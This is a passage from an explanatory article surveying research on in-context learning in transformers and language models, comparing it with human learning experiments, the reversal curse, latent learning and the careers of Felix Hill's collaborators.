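The researchers replaced the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. On nine tasks, accuracy at in-context learning was 51% lower than for models trained on clean text. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only about 2%. The models from the two kinds of damaged text did about equally well when the researchers trained them directly on the tasks, so the loss was mainly in learning from context.

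Parallel structures include exact repetitions, which induction heads could copy. When Chen and colleagues left those repetitions alone and damaged only the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 38%. It even fell by 82% on a task of copying the input. The two phrases in a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average.

The results from Chen and colleagues support the broad 2022 claim that in-context learning depends on structure in the training data, but they concern a different kind of structure. Burstiness in the 2022 sense means that the same item recurs, while a parallel structure can consist of two different items in the same pattern. Chen and colleagues did not vary how common words were, and they say it is unclear how parallel structures relate to rare words. They also started with models that could already learn from context, then trained them on text in which patterns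 broke off at random. That training could teach a model to stop relying on patterns, regardless of how it had learned to use them.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) did find a version of this fading in language models. They studied words that a model has rarely or never seen, which language models are known to handle badly. A form of in-context learning that depends on the structure of the input, not on familiar words, appeared early in training and quickly disappeared. They developed training methods, based on making a network forget some of its weights, that let this ability exist alongside in-weights learning. Their result concerns one form of in-context learning, and today's language models clearly keep others.

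### The same lessons for people and transformers

Ellie Pavlick, one of Anand's co-authors, also worked on a comparison with human learning, *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025). Psychologists have long known that the best order for examples depends on what people are learning. People do better with examples grouped in blocks by category when a simple rule defines each category, and with examples mixed when there is no simple rule. In the earlier human study that the paper took as its model, the advantage was 0.47 standard deviations for blocks and 0.33 for mixing. A common explanation is that people have two separate learning systems.

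Russin and colleagues proposed that a single network with both in-context and in-weights learning could show the same effects. They tested transformers, not new participants, on a version of the human task, with 64 items that varied in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. A transformer that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples, because when examples came in blocks it forgot the first category while learning the second. A transformer they had first trained to learn from context did better with blocks when the category followed a simple rule.

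The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because Russin and colleagues chose the preparatory training to give in-context learning the properties they wanted. That training consisted of rule-like tasks presented in blocks. Better evidence comes from large language models, which they tested, without further training, on a task that required combining rules. These models also did better when the task was presented in blocks.

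The same account explains why people often forget what they picked up easily. A network changes its weights in response to errors, so a network that can solve a task from context makes few errors and stores little. Co-author Michael Frank describes a similar process in the brain in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025). He says errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, and actions that people learn in context without errors engage long-term memory less.

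Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield did test people, in an experiment much closer to the 2022 one. Participants saw an image in the middle of a ring of seven images and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. Nobody told them that the right digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. They could discover this rule, which counts as in-context learning, or remember the digit for each image. There were four groups of about 30 people, which differed in how strongly the images were skewed towards a few common ones. Each person had 150 practice trials.

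| Practice images | People, new images (rule) | People, familiar images (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Extremely skewed (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Guessing would be correct 10% of the time. Small transformers showed the same reversal, and the change came at around α = 1 for both people and transformers. The human results replicated in a second sample of 120 people.

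The agreement is striking, but some of it comes from the task's design. At α = 4, one image appeared in 139 of the 150 practice trials, so participants had little reason to look for a rule. The memory test used the same skewed distribution of images, so the 97.4% mostly reflects remembering one image. The agreement at values of α between the extremes is more informative.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's findings also count against one of the best-known results of 2022, that a Zipfian distribution with α = 1 gives a network both abilities. At α = 1, they found that some transformers learned the rule and others memorised, and averaging the results made it look as if each did both. Larger transformers, with up to ten layers, behaved the same way. Only 4% of the people in the first experiment did well on both tests. However, Reddy found both abilities at α = 1 in a similar network, so the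 effect of α = 1 may depend on details of the task.

Another mixture, in which half the trials used equally common images and half used a skewed set (α = 2), worked better: 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both the rule and the digits. When the two kinds of practice were separated, people did better on the rule if the varied images came first, and remembered the digits just as well. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first, so they never learned both, whichever order was used.

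In a further experiment, 40 people moved a small window over a blurred screen so the researchers could see where they looked. Those who had practised with varied images usually found the matching image and then went to the digit three steps on. This resembles what an induction head does, except that the transformer linked every image to its digit at once, while people linked only the one they needed. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

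### Is attention necessary?

The most direct objection to the 2022 paper is that in-context learning does not strictly require attention. A reader could conclude otherwise from the paper's experiments, in which no recurrent network did better than chance at in-context learning. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) widened the comparison to thirteen designs, including older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, convolutional networks, and newer alternatives to the transformer such as Mamba and RWKV. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield acknowledge that LSTMs and even plain feed-forward networks can learn from context under some conditions.

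This weakens the general conclusion about design, but it doesn't affect the findings on burstiness, rare items or variety, which came from comparing transformers with one another. It also doesn't overturn the narrower result that recurrent networks failed on that task with that training. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same in their own task, where LSTMs and feed-forward networks with as many layers and weights as the transformer learned the practice trials easily but never learned the rule. They think transformers learn from context more dependably and in a wider range of settings, probably because attention gives them direct access to the context when they process the query.

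Another reply is mathematical and concerns the fixed size of a recurrent network's memory. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a proof that any recurrent model needs memory that grows at least in proportion to the number of items it must recall exactly. The paper also proves that, on its task, some rules for updating memory fail however large the memory is, while a rule with a suitable gate can succeed.

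These limits matter most for long contexts. The 2022 sequences had only eight labelled images, few enough for a modest memory to hold, so limited memory probably doesn't explain why the recurrent networks failed there. They may have been able to represent the solution but not learned it during training.

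## How did his collaborators carry methods from psychology into language model research?

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield compared people with transformers by giving both the same test. Hill's group had already used this method to study logical reasoning, in a paper that Andrew Lampinen and Ishita Dasgupta led, with Hill as last author. Lampinen has a PhD in cognitive psychology, and Dasgupta had worked in a computational cognitive science laboratory at Princeton, according to her web page.

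### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject matter of an argument changes how people judge its logic. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be people who are not students. People often accept the argument anyway, because its conclusion is true in real life. They are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", even though the logic is the same. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

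In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues asked whether language models make the same mistake as people. They wrote new problems because the classic ones are online and the models might have seen them in training. Some problems had statements that agreed with what people believe, some had statements that contradicted it, and some used nonsense words instead of real ones. They tested five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In 2023 they also recruited 625 people in the UK, who each answered one question from each of three tasks.

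On syllogisms like the one about students, people and all five models were more accurate when judging by believability would give the correct answer. Both erred mainly by accepting arguments because their conclusions were believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and three of the models depended more on the logic, while those of Chinchilla and one other model depended mostly on content. Individual problems that people often got wrong also tended to be hard for the models, and the models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly.

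An easier task began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." and offered two endings, one that followed from the premise and one that was true of real seas. People and models both did well, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Psychologists had used content effects as evidence that people have two reasoning systems, one intuitive and one logical. Here a single network showed both intuitive and logical behaviour, depending on the task and the prompt. A short instruction reduced Chinchilla's bias on the easier task, and a few worked examples brought its performance close to perfect. Today's models are much better at logic, so the error rates are out of date, but the work still shows that content effects can arise in a network that learns from text, without a special mechanism built in.

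### Rules and examples

A second study with Hill, from the same year, used a test of how learners categorize new things, which Dasgupta had developed with Erin Grant and Tom Griffiths. Suppose a learner is told that a red circle and a blue circle are each a "dax" and a blue square is a "fep", and must then name a red square. The simplest rule is that shape decides, which makes it a "fep". A learner who goes by resemblance should give each name half the time, because the red square is as similar to the red circle as it is to the blue square. Psychologists call the first approach rule-based and the second exemplar-based.

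Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave this test to small transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using lists of numbers in place of shapes and colours. When the transformer had learned the categories in its weights, it always followed the rule. When the examples were in its context, it split its answers evenly between the two names, as expected if it was judging by resemblance. A model that was guessing would also have used the third available name.

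This matters to anyone deciding whether to train a model on some information or put it in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion weights, however, behaved differently from the small transformers. Chan and colleagues tested it only in context, using words for shapes and colours. Because the model already tended to choose names by colour, they measured how far its answers shifted from a control condition in which shape and colour predicted the name equally well. By this measure, it partly followed rules. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with 1 billion hardly at all.

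Making the small transformers larger did not lead them to follow rules in context, but training them on problems that needed a rule did. Chan and colleagues suspect that language contains many such problems and that only large models learn from them. The training experiment is weak support for this because its sequences had the same form as the test, so it leaves open whether ordinary text also teaches transformers to follow rules.

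### A wider definition

Lampinen, Chan, Singh and Murray Shanahan took these questions further in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), which Hill did not co-author. They argued that researchers had concentrated on too narrow a case, the usual experiment in which a model sees a few inputs with their answers, then a new input. Language models also adapt to instructions, explanations and roles, and can continue a series of numbers. Lampinen and colleagues proposed that in-context learning covers any use of earlier items to predict later ones, provided the model has learned this use from many sequences.

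They define the tasks that call for it by comparing two ideal predictors. One sees everything so far, *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>t</sub>. The other sees only the current item, *o*<sub>t</sub>, and its position, *t*. If *L* is a predictor's error, the task requires context when, on average,

*L*(*o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>) < *L*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, *t*)

(The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its wording makes clear that the predictor with context should have the lower error.) The position serves to rule out trivial cases, such as always reciting the same list, where position alone is enough to make the prediction.

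Ordinary reading passes this test. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to use the first half to work out what "it" is. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb is "feed" because its subject is the plural "boys", even though the singular "Fred" is nearer. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may develop their more impressive abilities partly from simple ones like these, perhaps by reusing the same internal parts. They did not test this by training a model.

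They admit that a definition this broad might seem to make the term useless. But they argue that a model which reads a truly new definition and then answers questions with it has learned something, and that no sharp line separates this from simpler uses of context. They want researchers to study how far each kind of learning generalizes by asking whether the model can learn something new, whether it can learn the same thing from examples and from instructions, and whether it can use what it has learned in a form it was not shown, for instance by applying a rule about whole numbers to fractions.

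### The same facts in the prompt and in training

The third question had already come up in research on facts. Language models trained on a statement such as "B's mother is A" often can't identify A's son, a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse". The models can easily do so when the statement is in the prompt.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash matched information. They either fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a set of documents, or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because much of the material was redundant and long prompts confused the model.

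One set of training documents described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The documents gave her name before the description. In the test, the model saw the description and had to choose her name over three wrong ones. It was nearly perfect when the documents were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Other celebrities had appeared in both orders, so the model had been trained to produce their names after a description, and it chose those names whatever the question. The wrong answers offered therefore explain part of the gap between the two scores.

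The next sets used nonsense words so the model could not already know the answers. Two of them adapted problems from the content effects study, one with statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Putting the information in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but its advantage on these reversals was smaller. The largest set followed research on how people organise knowledge about animals and objects. It had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, with "gruds" standing for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Here the model answered some reversed questions after fine-tuning alone, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Using the prompt had almost no advantage for categories with only one fact in the articles.

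Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model read the training documents in its context and write out what follows from them, such as rephrasings, reversals and links between documents. They then added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt on the celebrities, and often better on the animals and objects. The added text contains no new information, but it puts the existing information in a form the model can use later. The method requires more computation during training, and they tested it on only one model.

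An outside group, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), got a different result with a different kind of task in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They used six artificial languages, whose strings of symbols follow grammatical rules but have no meaning. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and checked whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better than learning in the prompt on new strings from the same language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the one in the examples. Learning in the prompt also varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

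Both findings can be true, because the 2025 questions mostly required drawing a conclusion from a fact, while the 2026 test required picking up a pattern from many examples. But the 2026 result counts against a general claim that models generalize better from context. The advantage seems to be for inference, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one group and one model.

### Who taught Aristotle?

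Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water they pass in a maze, but if they are hungry the next time, they rush to the food. They learned where it was before this was useful to them, which psychologists have called latent learning since the 1920s. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example of this failure. They illustrate this with a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question of whom Plato taught.

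| Question | Sentence in context | No sentence in context |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

The model has learned the fact and can reverse a relation, but it can't combine the two unless the sentence stating the fact is in its context. A real language model's training data would describe Plato and Aristotle in many wordings, so the experiments used invented material. One network trained on 20,000 relations between invented entities and on the reverse of all but 200 of them. It could recall the facts and reverse a relation in context, but it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Another network learned codes that replaced one symbol with another. It could recite a whole code, but failed to encode symbols that had appeared only in the code's definition.

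Lampinen and colleagues proposed episodic memory, a store of specific past experiences, as a remedy. They gave a second set of networks the relevant training document in context, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. These networks did very well on the missing reversals and on the codes. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor training on more text at a time helped much.

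The networks also had to be trained to use their context. When the researchers left out training examples that contained both a fact and its reverse in a single document, accuracy on the reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document. Without similar examples for the codes, it was about 6%. So memory helps little unless the network has learned to learn from context, the ability whose origins Hill's group had studied. In a version of the rats' maze, memory also helped agents reach objects that had never been their goal, but they still failed often.

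In all of these experiments, the researchers picked out the right document for the network. A working system would have to find it among everything it had read, which people often fail to do too. Writing out inferences before training avoids the search but requires guessing which questions will come up. Lampinen and colleagues expect a good system to combine search with inferences written in advance. They return to the theory of hippocampus and cortex that Chan's team had drawn on in 2022, which originally explained how people learn new things without losing old knowledge. They add that the fast store in the hippocampus might let people use an experience for purposes they did not have at the time. The animal evidence is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

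Hill's name appears in all three of these later papers, but only in the references. The 2024 paper cites his 2021 agent, which learned the names of objects by exploring, as a case study of the broader spectrum. The 2025 comparison cites three papers he co-authored, including both described above. The latent learning paper cites four, and its maze is based on one he designed with Chan, Lampinen and Pierre Richemond.

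### Similar behaviour and different mechanisms

People and language models can give the same answers without working in the same way, just as a calculator and a schoolchild can both answer 144 when asked for 12 times 12. The introduction to Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, raises the question of whether models think like people or have become human-like by other means. Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, argues that they are more like people than is usually supposed.

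Lampinen's answer is more cautious and partly concerns method. He presents his 2022 paper on sentences nested inside one another as a case study in how to compare models with people. The Wason selection task, the third in the content effects study, shows why this comparison is difficult. Four cards show, for example, D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

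Lampinen and colleagues had people and models choose exactly two cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. People as a whole did no better than that, even after the researchers recruited 360 more and offered a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules. The models were also better with realistic rules, and generally more accurate than people. When they were wrong, people tended to choose the two cards the rule mentions. The models did this less and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues say these differences may point to different underlying processes.

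It is uncertain whether the models' mistakes really differed from people's. When the researchers scored the models' answers in another way, the mistakes looked more like people's in some cases. People could also change their choice of cards before submitting it, while a model had to give both cards at once. The way a test is given can make models and people behave differently, and they can also behave alike through different mechanisms.

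The other part of the answer is rational analysis, which Wurgaft and colleagues later applied to in-context learning. Most arguments people meet are about familiar things, so relying on their beliefs to judge an argument usually helps them. Most text a model has to predict is also believable, so the same habit lowers its error. On this view, people and models behave alike because they face similar problems, though their mechanisms may well differ. The models may instead have copied the habit from text that people wrote, and Lampinen and colleagues accept both explanations as possible. They suggest changing a model's training data to find out which features produce the effect, as the group had done for in-context learning, but they did not do so themselves.

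### What the four collaborators do now

The Transmitter's *Stephanie Chan* describes Chan as a research scientist at DeepMind. She has turned to continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release. In a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, she presented tests of the idea that context helps a network identify its current task, so that new training disrupts less of what it has already learned. She also warned, as she had in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025), that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume that the model stays the same.

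Lampinen has reportedly moved to Anthropic, although in April 2026 his page still listed him as a staff research scientist at DeepMind. He too writes about continual learning. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, on the blog infinitefaculty, he argues that large models forget much less than researchers once feared. He cites a recent preprint in which he and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of size to a larger model's ability to retain something rare until it comes up again. He thinks the harder problem is making what a model learns in one context useful in later ones. One possible solution is to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights, since people have no such boundary.

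In December 2025, Aaditya K. Singh still described himself as a PhD student at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, supervised by Andrew Saxe and Hill (*Aaditya K. Singh*). His most recent paper listed in ML Anthology (*Singh, Aaditya K*) is from 2026 and compares how in-context learning and fine-tuning progress in language models.

Dasgupta was a research scientist at DeepMind in New York as of September 2025, according to her page. In a 2026 paper listed on ML Anthology's page *Dasgupta, Ishita*, she, Pavlick and others report that language models' internal representations reflect people's judgments of how plausible an event is.
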